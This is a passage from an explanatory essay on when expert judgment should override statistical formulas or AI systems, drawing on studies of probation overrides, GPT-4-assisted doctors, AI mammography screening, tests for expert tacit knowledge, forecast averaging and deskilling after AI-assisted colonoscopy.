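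Another of the three, on chest pain, comes closer to settling that. A care pathway classified 66 patients as low-risk and ready for early discharge, but doctors ordered heart tests for 19 of them anyway. None of the 19 had a major heart problem during follow-up, so the overrides delayed their discharge with no visible benefit. If the doctors had followed the pathway, 53% of patients would have gone home early instead of 40%. However, 19 patients is a small sample. Even if one in ten such patients had major heart problems, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing none in a group that size.

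Two trials in Argentina required doctors treating children with pneumonia to follow a rule, without a veto. Antibiotic use fell and the children did no worse. The trials don't show that the lack of a veto caused these results, because the patients and the rule were different, but they do weaken the fear that following a formula must harm someone.

Sanders and colleagues judged 20 of the 27 trials to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least three respects, and only three of the 27 had patients' health as their main outcome. The doctors nearly always knew which group they were in, and doctors who know that someone is counting their prescriptions may write fewer.

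### Working with AI

Computer scientists have repeated the clinicians' experiment many times with AI systems in place of the rule. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People did better with AI than without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone. Leli and Filskov had found the same shortfall with their clinicians 40 years earlier.

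The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One explanation is that telling good advice from bad takes skill at the task, so the people with the most to gain from the AI are the worst at recognising when it is right. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

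The AI systems in those experiments are old, and many were much weaker than current language models. Later trials with doctors used better systems. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access to GPT-4 were free to adopt its answers but mostly failed to benefit from them.

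In a second trial, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), the same group asked 92 doctors how they would manage a patient's care. This time the model raised doctors' scores by about 6.5 percentage points. Doctors who used it did about as well as the model alone, so having the final say made little difference. In both trials the doctors worked from written cases, so they could not notice anything at a bedside that the model had missed.

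The trials that Wang and colleagues pooled gave similarly mixed results. GPT-4 is far behind today's models. If the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, the doctor's veto will do more harm as the models improve, unless doctors learn to use it less.

People can also lose the benefit of an AI system without overruling it. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of a medical problem. When language models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a group that did not use them. The people using the models often left out symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the several the model offered.

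The most encouraging result comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report on MASAI, a trial with nearly 106,000 women. For half of them, software scored every mammogram, marked suspicious areas, and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists made the final decision in both groups. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. The software group had almost the same rate of false alarms and required 44% less reading. In a follow-up by Gommers and colleagues (2026), slightly fewer women in the software group developed cancer between screenings.

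In MASAI, the software directed the radiologists' attention and they judged what they saw, instead of being given a finished answer to accept or reject. No group in the trial relied on the software alone, so the trial can't show whether letting radiologists overrule the software did better than using the software alone.

### Overrides that help

Business forecasters overrule formulas more often than almost anyone, and they find out every month whether they were right. A computer predicts demand for each product from past sales, and a planner then adjusts the number. Selective labels are hardly a problem here, because the product goes on sale whatever the planner predicts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on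 average.

Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. A planner who doubles a forecast usually has a definite reason that past sales can't reflect, such as a promotion that starts next week. Someone who adds 3% is more likely to be fiddling with a number that the computer had already worked out from those sales.

Planners who lowered a forecast improved it much more often than planners who raised one, and the upward changes were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. Probation officers also err mostly upward, though probably for another reason. An officer gets blamed when someone under light supervision commits a crime, but nobody complains when a harmless man is closely supervised. In both jobs, hope or fear can lead people to adjust the number the same way in case after case, whereas decisive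 facts should sometimes justify raising it and sometimes lowering it.

Some agencies use this as a check. The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* cites a suggested standard under which 5% to 15% of final assessments differ from the score, half of them upward and half downward. The standard would catch the worst practices in the table above, but it can't guarantee good ones. The officers in Guay and Parent's study overrode 6.5% of the scores, a rate within that range, lowering 144 and raising 93, and still made prediction worse.

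Requiring a reason isn't enough either. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, defend a place for officers' judgment partly because an officer may recognise a rare event that the formula leaves out. They also warn that people in the justice system tend to focus on information that doesn't predict anything. The federal officers had to justify each discretionary override in full, and they most often cited substance abuse, in about a quarter of cases. The risk tool already scores substance abuse, so an officer who cites it is usually counting it twice.

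The overrides that helped mostly rested on a definite fact that the formula could not take into account, and the adjustment was large enough to reflect that fact. They came more often from a minority of people who were good at overriding than from the typical person in the job, and they helped most when the formula was weak. An agency can look for such overrides in its own files. Federal officers' reasons are on record for 11,502 discretionary overrides, so the agency could check, for each reason, whether the people whose scores were overridden did worse than others with the same score, allowing for the extra supervision. It could then accept only the reasons that pass this check.

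## When does a person on the spot know something the formula does not?

An agency that records overrides for years can find out which of its experts to listen to. It can also ask whether people in the job learn things that a formula misses.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl, who were as sceptical of clinical judgment as anyone, allowed that experts might have the advantage when they can apply a well-supported theory, spot a rare event that decides the case, or recognise a complex pattern.

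A good theory can predict something that has never happened. An engineer can work out that a new kind of bridge will fail under a certain load without any past failures to count. But the theory has to be sound, and the expert has to be able to measure the things it refers to. The clinic staff who thought that Jones had a hidden problem with mother figures had neither a sound theory nor a way to measure what it referred to. Meehl's broken leg is the standard example of a rare event. People recognise patterns such as faces and expressions easily without being able to say how, but recognising a pattern is different from knowing what it predicts. MMPI users saw meaningful patterns in their patients' profiles, but Goldberg's sum of five scores was still more accurate than they were.

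### A regular environment and prompt feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. The two psychologists came from opposite camps. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if it seemed to work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He felt that he got to know the candidates and could foresee how they would do in combat, and he still felt this after the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no validity.

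They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning it contains cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, even if the expert can't name them. The expert must also have learned those cues through long practice, with feedback that comes quickly and is hard to misread.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. A newborn with an infection tends to show early signs of it, and a nurse soon learns whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain at first how they did it, but the researchers worked out which signs they were responding to by asking about particular cases. A few of these signs were the opposite of what doctors look for in an infected adult. Some had not yet appeared in textbooks or journals, so a formula built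 from the textbooks of the time would have missed them.

Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but their environment isn't regular enough for them to develop reliable intuition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. A trader who has done well for years may feel as sure of his hunches as the nurse does of hers, but Kahneman and Klein warn that such confidence is a poor guide to who is right.

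Feedback can also mislead. In one story, an early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

These conditions determine whether a skill can develop, but they don't establish that it is more accurate than a formula. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their colleagues' opinion and their record of success. Kahneman and Klein note that a clinician can be better than a novice by this standard and still predict less accurately than a weighted sum. They expect formulas to do better when the cues are weak, because people have trouble finding weak cues and using them consistently, and also when the cues are almost perfect, because people's attention occasionally lapses. An expert therefore has the best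 chance between these extremes.

People can be good at some parts of their job and bad at others, so a job title isn't enough to tell us whether to trust their judgment. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, such as livestock judges and test pilots, and others in which they perform poorly, such as court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly. A prison psychologist might likewise be better at one part of her work than another. She may become good at judging agitation because she soon finds out whether a man she thought was agitated starts a fight that afternoon, but she may never hear whether he committed a crime two years after his release.

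### Can the expert tell apart cases that look the same to the formula?

An expert may know something the formula doesn't and still predict less accurately because she weighs everything else badly, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether she has this extra knowledge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for it that uses cases with the same recorded data. Any algorithm restricted to those data must treat these cases alike. If the expert's judgments still track the outcomes, she must be responding to something outside the data.

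In symbols, the test tries to reject the hypothesis

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where X is the recorded data, Ŷ is the expert's prediction and Y is the outcome. The hypothesis means that, for people with the same X, knowing what the expert predicted tells us nothing more about the outcome.

Suppose a doctor has decided whether to admit each of 40 patients to hospital. An analyst sorts them into 20 pairs of patients whose records are identical, then checks who turned out to need hospital care. An error is either admitting someone who didn't need it or sending home someone who did.

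| Pairs | Doctor's decisions | Who needed hospital | Doctor's errors | Errors after swapping her decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Admitted one, sent one home | Only the patient she admitted | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | Admitted one, sent one home | Only the patient she sent home | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | Admitted both | Neither | 20 | 20 |

The analyst now flips a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swaps the doctor's two decisions. He counts the errors in the resulting set, then repeats this many times. If the doctor was relying only on the record, or guessing, her actual number of errors should be typical of the counts produced by the coin flips.

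She made 22 errors. Swapping changes nothing in the last ten pairs, so to match her, coin flips must put at least nine of the first ten pairs the right way round. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible results for ten coins do that, or about 1%. She was either very lucky or using something that wasn't in the record.

Yet a rule could be far more accurate than the doctor. A rule that used only the record could admit everyone in the first ten pairs and nobody in the last ten, and make 10 errors against her 22. She makes more errors because she admits too many people whose records show that they are safe. If the hospital automatically sent home the 20 patients in the last ten pairs and followed her decisions for the rest, it would make two errors. An analyst would have to confirm this on new patients, since he chose the rule after seeing the outcomes.

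### Emergency doctors and the bleeding score

Alur and colleagues ran their test on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often decide whom to admit using the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Alur and colleagues counted a patient as needing admission if he needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

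The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need it. Their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 2 would have been right 66% of the time. It would have caught 97% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine inputs. Because the doctors admitted nearly everyone, swapping the two decisions in a pair changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs. In 42 of those, the doctor had admitted the patient who needed admission and sent the other one home. This would almost never happen by chance, so the doctors evidently used information that the score did not.

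It's less clear that the information was tacit. The score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, for example, which a doctor can ask. It also groups laboratory results into bands, so two patients with the same inputs can have somewhat different blood values, and a doctor can tell them apart by reading the exact figures. The test detects information missing from the formula's inputs, whether or not the expert could write it down.

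The study's definition of a bad outcome may also have made the doctors look more accurate than they were. A patient who is admitted can easily have an urgent procedure, while someone with the same bleeding who is sent home might recover without one, and both decisions would then count as correct. Alur and colleagues think this problem is much reduced because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on the procedure, and because they could see which patients came back. They acknowledge that their test doesn't handle predictions that influence the outcome.

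A later paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), examined how much the doctors' extra information improved predictions for the same patients. Few patients have exactly the same record, so the researchers sorted them into seven groups within which a family of simple algorithms could not predict who was at risk. The doctors' decisions still correlated with the outcome within these groups. But adding the decisions to a prediction based on the groups alone reduced the average squared error on 724 new patients only from .144 to .136, a difference that could have been due to chance.

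Using the doctors selectively looked more promising. One policy followed the doctor's decision for one group of patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. It caught 97.4% of the patients who needed hospital care, while the doctors caught 99.7%. It admitted 53.6% of those who didn't need care, while the doctors admitted 77.0%. If 420 in every 1,000 patients need care, the policy would miss about ten more of them than the doctors and avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions. It would fall short of the 99% minimum catch rate in medical guidelines. Its figures probably overstate its performance, because it was picked out of 2,187 policies that the researchers compared on the same 724 patients.

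### Extra information that doesn't raise the hit rate

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found a similar pattern among radiologists looking for a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists did no better overall than eight algorithms from a public competition. But all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapse in the same 148 patients, nearly 30% of the sample, and in this group the radiologists' readings correlated more closely with the true diagnosis than the algorithms' did. Any positive correlation would have been enough, because the algorithms gave all these patients the same answer and so had a correlation of zero.

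The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of the 42 but missed 17, 29 and 7 of the 106. They got 107, 97 and 107 patients right, compared with 106 for the algorithms. The radiologists could partly tell apart patients whom the algorithms couldn't, but replacing the algorithms' answer with a radiologist's would have left accuracy about the same or lowered it. With two of the three, a hospital would miss almost one collapsed lung for every false alarm it avoided, and most hospitals would refuse that trade.

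These radiologists saw only the X-rays, as the algorithms did, so they had no private information about the patients. Whatever they added came from reading the image differently, which is closer to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. However, the "true" diagnosis was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so some of their agreement with it may reflect habits that radiologists share rather than the state of the patient's lungs.

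College advisers have private information because students talk to them. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines five advisers at Georgia State University who worked with an algorithm that flagged students at risk. Georgia State was one of eleven institutions in a randomised trial of intensive advising, and the only one where the programme had significant benefits. The advisers' students earned better grades and were more likely to graduate within six years than students with ordinary advising.

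The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of action they took, such as suggesting a change of schedule or a visit to a careers counsellor. For five of these kinds, students with similar records had different outcomes depending on whether the adviser had taken the action. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that the advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked to target about two in three of their actions. In their notes, the advisers mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

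The word "plausibly" is needed because advice is meant to change what happens. Suppose an adviser sends some students to a tutor, and they later get better grades than others with the same record. She may have picked out the students who would benefit most, but tutoring might also help everybody equally, or she might have sent keen students who would have improved anyway. Schechtman and colleagues prove that we can't tell which explanation is right using only records of what advisers did and what happened next. An adviser's actions have to pass the test if she is using private information to target them well, but passing doesn't prove that she is.

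In Grove's synthesis, experts beat the formula in eight studies, and in seven of those they had more data than the formula did. Experts also scored above zero on average on C, the lens model's measure of knowledge beyond the recorded cues. Neither finding shows that experts should have the final say, because someone with useful private information can still be right less often than the formula, as the emergency doctors were.

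### Averaging a manager and a model

If the expert and the formula each have something the other lacks, it makes sense to combine them. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business settings. In all five, combining the forecasts beat using either alone. On average, the combination explained .09 more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two did alone, a 16% improvement. Blattberg and Hoch also examined a rule of thumb that weights the manager and the model equally.

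Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. If the model forecasts sales of 110 and the manager forecasts 94 when the true figure is 100, their average of 102 is closer than either. More generally, suppose that neither forecaster tends to be too high or too low, that their typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, and that their errors have a correlation of r. The average squared error of the combined forecast is then

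(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2rσ₁σ₂) / 4

If the manager's and the model's errors are unrelated, a fifty-fifty average of their forecasts is more accurate than the better forecast alone as long as the worse one's average squared error is less than three times as large. If the errors have a correlation of .5, the limit drops to about 1.7 times. The average is therefore a good choice when manager and model are about equally accurate, but a bad one if the model improves a great deal and the manager doesn't.

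The managers in this scheme supply a forecast that is then combined arithmetically, whereas doctors who receive an AI system's prediction usually have to combine it with their own opinion in their heads. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by varying what professional radiologists could see. The radiologists did better when they received contextual information that the AI lacked, but receiving the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

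Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although the two overlap. Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are even before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it raises them to four to one, or 80%. If the AI flags the patient because of the same shadow, the flag adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats it as separate evidence of equal strength would multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to one, and end up 94% sure.

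Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. That would preserve the value of private information in the cases where it matters most, but it is hard to decide which cases those are before anyone has gathered the information.

### Faulty scores and outdated rules

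Everything so far assumes that the formula is working as intended. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied what happens when it isn't. Screeners at a child-welfare hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. For some cases, the system displayed a miscalculated score. The screeners' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were taking it into account. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

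To be useful here, the screeners only had to notice when a score didn't fit the family they were reading about. A person can do this well even if her own predictions are less accurate than a correctly calculated score, much as someone who is bad at mental arithmetic can tell that a restaurant bill of £4,000 must be a mistake.

A formula can also gradually become less accurate as conditions change from those in the cases used to build it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah list this among the limits of their method, which assumes that the relationship between data and outcomes stays the same. Kahneman and Klein would use an algorithm only if changing circumstances are unlikely to make it obsolete. A loan officer who hears that the town's main factory is closing knows that defaults will rise, months before the rise appears in the lender's data.

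Yu and Kuncel found that even random weights can beat experts. This suggests that if the ideal weights shift over the years, a formula that keeps its old ones should usually lose little accuracy and may still rank people better than an expert would.

That reply is convincing about weights but doesn't cover everything that can change. A cue may start to predict the opposite outcome, and a formula that still adds it when it should subtract it can lose most of its validity. Outcomes may also become rarer or more common for everybody, as happened with the Illinois parole table of 1938. The formula would then still rank people correctly, but its probabilities would be wrong, and so would any decision based on a fixed cutoff.

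Keeping records can reveal a change in the overall rate without any expert intuition. Suppose a formula gives each of 200 parolees a 30% chance of violating parole, but the true rate has dropped to 20%. The parole board would expect about 60 violations and see about 40, a gap roughly three times as large as chance would typically produce. But the board would learn this only after the parolees had had time to violate parole.

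The person on the spot may notice a change sooner, but the same change can make her own experience outdated. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters whose earlier fires had not prepared them for a skyscraper whose steel had unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. Klein regards the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise, but recognising one is different from knowing what will happen next. A loan officer who hears about the factory has a good reason to tell the lender that its formula needs attention, but not yet a good reason to think she can pick out which of the workers will default.

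### Do experts lose their skill?

Kahneman and Klein conclude that people must keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment. They add that this is hard to do well, because operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency known as automation bias. An inattentive operator may still have the skill to step in if someone alerts her. Losing the skill itself would be more serious, and Kahneman and Klein's second condition gives a reason to expect that. If experts acquire intuition through long practice with feedback, a system that takes over the practice could also stop new experts from developing.

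The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

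The doctors were experienced, and their detection rate fell within months. But the study compared different patients at different times, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to being prompted, in which case a few weeks without the software might restore their old detection rate. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then compare how many adenomas they found when all of them worked without it.

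## Can tacit knowledge be used without handing over the decision?

An expert can know something the formula leaves out and still make worse decisions than the formula would, as the emergency doctors did with their bleeding patients. One way for a hospital to use her knowledge while avoiding those mistakes is to have her observe and rate the patient, then use a rule to combine her ratings.

The Apgar score, used in delivery rooms, draws on tacit knowledge but combines it by a fixed rule. Soon after a birth, someone gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then adds up the points. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, call it a famous example of a very simple rule that works. A midwife can count heartbeats, but she judges muscle tone by look and feel.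 She can score it without explaining to a stranger what good tone feels like, which she might struggle to do.

### Observing and combining are separate jobs

Sawyer built his 1966 review on this separation because he thought psychologists had paid too much attention to how clinicians combine information and too little to how well they measure things. *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) reprints Sawyer's tally of how often each of six methods predicted significantly better or worse than the method it was compared with.

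| Source of the data | Combined by | Comparisons | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 8 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| People | Rule | 12 | 8% | 76% | 16% |
| Tests and records | People | 12 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Tests and records | Rule | 32 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | People | 24 | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Both | Rule | 10 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

In 44 comparisons, people who combined the data in their heads never did significantly better. Even when they had both observations and test scores, they did worse more than a third of the time, while rules that used both kinds of data never did worse.

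The tally is weaker evidence that the observations were useful. Rules that used only tests and records also never lost, so no rule that added observations significantly beat one of them. Either nobody compared the two kinds of rule, or the difference was too small to count as a win.

Studies of managers test this more directly. Pederson describes one from IBM, in which Wollowick and McNamara predicted how much managers' responsibilities would grow. Tests, scores on practical exercises and ratings of personal characteristics each correlated at roughly .4 with the outcome, and a formula using all three reached .62. When the assessors combined the information themselves, the correlation was only .37. But Wollowick and McNamara did not cross-validate the formula, so .62 is too high by an unknown amount. In an earlier study by Glaser, Schwartz and Flanagan, adding interviews and practical exercises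 to two ability tests raised the correlation only from .27 to about .33.

Pederson's results show how much cross-validation can matter. He compared predictions about two samples of 54 Canadian public servants with their supervisors' ratings six months later. For decision making, a five-cue formula had correlations of .37 and .39 in the samples used to fit it, but .14 and .21 when he applied each sample's weights to the other. A single rating of how candidates had handled a tray of paperwork, which needed no fitted weights, did better than the cross-validated formula, at .33 and .27. None of the differences between methods was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 54 people per sample.

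The psychologist Robert Holt objected that such contests are unfair because a statistician can try out his weights on one sample before the real test, while a clinician gets no such practice. Holt wanted clinicians to make predictions for a trial group first, study their hits and misses, and rate the traits that seemed to matter. A statistician would then correlate those ratings with the outcome, and everyone would repeat the exercise on a second group. Pederson cites a reply by Campbell and colleagues that this is essentially the statistical method. Holt's version does end with the clinician rating traits and the statistician working out how well the ratings predict the outcome, much as in Sawyer's arrangement.

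### Einhorn's pathologists

Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease is the clearest example of how experts can notice useful information but fail to use it well in their overall judgments. Three pathologists' ratings of separate tissue features helped to predict survival, but their overall ratings of severity did not.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, adds that on some of the overall ratings, patients whose disease was rated as worse lived slightly longer. All 193 patients died. Einhorn's formulas predicted survival using only the features that the pathologists had rated by eye. He built the formulas with data from 100 patients and tested them on the other 93, so their modest success was not just the result of fitting chance patterns.

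A patient who wanted to know how long he had left would have learned more from the formula than from the pathologists. Their task might excuse them, since they were judging severity, which isn't quite the same as forecasting survival.

Dawes argues that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. He compares them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts do but know which ones to look at. Kahneman and Klein's condition about feedback may explain the difference. A teacher looking at the same slide can immediately correct a trainee who misidentifies a cell, but the trainee learns how long the patient lived only years later, if at all.

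The formulas would not have stayed useful forever. In *Lack of prognostic value of histopathologic parameters in Hodgkin's disease*, d'Amore, Lee and colleagues studied 123 later patients who had received radiation for one type of the disease while it was still limited. Tissue features did not predict these patients' long-term survival. An effective treatment can change what a pathologist's observations mean for the patient, even though the pathologist may see the same things in a slide as before.

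Ratings are also useful only if they depend mainly on the slide and not on who is looking at it. Pathologists agree about some features more easily than others. In *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease* (Holman, Matz and colleagues, 1983), nine pathologists had comparatively little trouble agreeing on whether nodules and one distinctive type of cell were present. For *CD163 Immunohistochemistry Is Superior to CD68 in Predicting Outcome*, five specialists rated two stains for a type of immune cell in 88 patients. The reliability of their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was .70 for CD163 and .50 for CD68, and CD163 was also the better predictor.

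Averaging several people's ratings helps with this. If one person's ratings have a reliability of r, the average of n people's ratings has a reliability of

n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

If one rater's scores have a reliability of .50, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of .67, and the average of five has a reliability of .83. A rating's validity is proportional to the square root of its reliability. A feature that would have a validity of .40 if measured perfectly would therefore have a validity of about .28 when scored by one rater and about .37 when five raters' scores are averaged. A hospital can gain this accuracy without asking any of the five to make a prognosis.

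### Rating what one can't explain

The 30 items in Wittman's scale for predicting the results of shock therapy were much vaguer than the pathologists' ratings of visible tissue. None was a test score, and even the more definite ones, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, came from case histories and psychiatric examinations. Grove and Meehl point out that psychiatrists made these sorts of inferences every day. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on the importance earlier studies had given each item, rather than fitting them to her patients' outcomes.

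Across all 343 patients, the scale predicted the correct outcome, out of five categories, for about 81%, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for everyone would have been right for 41%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced the hospital's later assessment of patients' outcomes, which would have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

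A psychiatrist who rated a patient as "oral-erotic" was applying a theory that few psychologists would now defend. His explanation was wrong, but his rating could still help the scale if what he was responding to in the patient was related to recovery. The same is true if he has no explanation. Polanyi's student at the bedside can't state how he recognises a disease, but he can record how strongly a patient seems to have it. A rule can use his rating only if he rates every patient in the same way and someone knows roughly how the rating relates to the outcome.

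However, we can't tell from Wittman's published totals how much the vague items contributed. The duration of the illness and a few other plain facts may account for most of the predictive accuracy.

### An overall opinion as one more cue

An expert who can't name the features she is responding to can still record an overall opinion, as Laune's inmates did. A formula can then use that opinion, as the best surgical tools did.

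Whether such an opinion improves a formula depends on how accurate it is and how much it repeats what the formula already contains. Let r_f be the formula's validity, r_o the opinion's validity, and r_fo the correlation between the two. The opinion deserves a positive weight only if

r_o > r_f · r_fo

Suppose the formula has a validity of .50 and the opinion .30. If the two correlate at .60, the opinion adds nothing, because .50 × .60 is also .30. If they correlate at only .20, the best combination of the two has a validity of about .54. The opinion is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it contains more information that the formula lacks.

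Meijer and colleagues report that adding an overall rating to a hiring formula generally doesn't improve decisions, but doesn't harm them either unless the rating gets a large weight. An interviewer who has read the test scores will probably let them influence her rating, which then repeats much of what is already in the formula. An employer could reduce the overlap by asking for her rating before she sees the scores.

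One exception is *Making decisions from an interview*, by Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, which used a large database of structured interviews in which interviewers had rated candidates on set dimensions. Combining those ratings by rule predicted the outcome better than the interviewers' global judgments did. Using both was the most accurate, so the global judgments evidently contained something the ratings had missed. An employer can't tell in advance whether its own interviewers are like these, but it can find out by recording their global judgments for a few years and checking whether adding them improves the formula.

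Meijer and colleagues also describe a looser arrangement, in which the rule produces a score and the interviewer may then adjust it. They expect managers to accept this more readily than strict use of the rule but to predict less accurately, which fits the record of overrides in hiring and probation. A rule can instead narrow a large pool of applicants before managers choose among the finalists. A poor choice does less damage at that stage, because most of the remaining candidates are good. Structured professional judgment leaves the last step to the expert too, and in Guy's survey it did about as well as actuarial tools.

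### Rules that experts help to design

Experts can also contribute before there are any cases to rate, by choosing the cues and saying whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes, for example, proposed predicting a couple's happiness by subtracting their rate of arguing from their rate of lovemaking. Among 42 couples who had kept count, only two of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy ones did. In a second group, the difference correlated .40 with happiness, although neither rate alone was a significant predictor.

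Experts can also set the weights. Meijer and colleagues give an example with invented candidates for a management job, scored from 1 to 5 on an ability test, conscientiousness, life history and an interview. One candidate scores 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 4, and another scores 4, 4, 3.5 and 2. With equal weights, the second candidate leads by 13.5 to 13. If the managers decide that ability and the interview should count double, the first leads by 20.5 to 19.5. But weights seldom matter much, so the managers' knowledge of the job would usually be more useful for choosing what to measure.

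Pathfinder, a computer system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, is a more ambitious rule of this kind. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* describes two versions, one that treated each tissue feature as separate evidence and one that accounted for features that tend to occur together. In the final phase of the evaluation, Pathfinder was at least as accurate as the expert who helped build it. The system still relies on pathologists to examine the tissue under a microscope and report what they see.

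Designing a rule this way requires experts to know which features they use, and they may not. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* raises the possibility that clinicians have little insight into their own decisions and list factors other than the ones they use. If so, a rule built from their lists would leave out their tacit knowledge. Asking about particular cases may bring some of it out, as it did with the neonatal nurses. If that fails, an overall rating may still pick up some of what their lists omit.

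### Facts that have no box on the form

Someone has to design a rating scale before the case arrives, so the scale has no place for a fact nobody foresaw. Sawyer himself complained that comparisons of experts with formulas tended to exclude observations that didn't fit the categories set in advance.

An overall rating can't adequately convey a rare, decisive fact, because its weight reflects how informative it has been in ordinary cases. Suppose a ward's formula adds two percentage points of risk for each step on a five-point scale of the nurse's worry. One night the nurse discovers that a colleague has hung the wrong blood. Raising her rating from 1 to 5 adds only eight points, but the patient's risk has risen far more than that. Her everyday unease can go into the formula, but the ward needs a separate way for her to report a rare, confirmed fact and act on it at once.

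Written notes can help with facts that are unforeseen but not urgent. A nurse can write down anything, and a current language model can read thousands of old notes and rate each one for signs of confusion, for example. If those ratings predict how patients did, the hospital can add them to its formula, even if nobody thought of confusion as a cue when the nurses wrote the notes. The software in the Swedish breast-screening trial did a similar job with images. But a nurse may not bother to write down a vague unease, and a model can't rate it unless it's in the notes, so someone still has to ask her about it.

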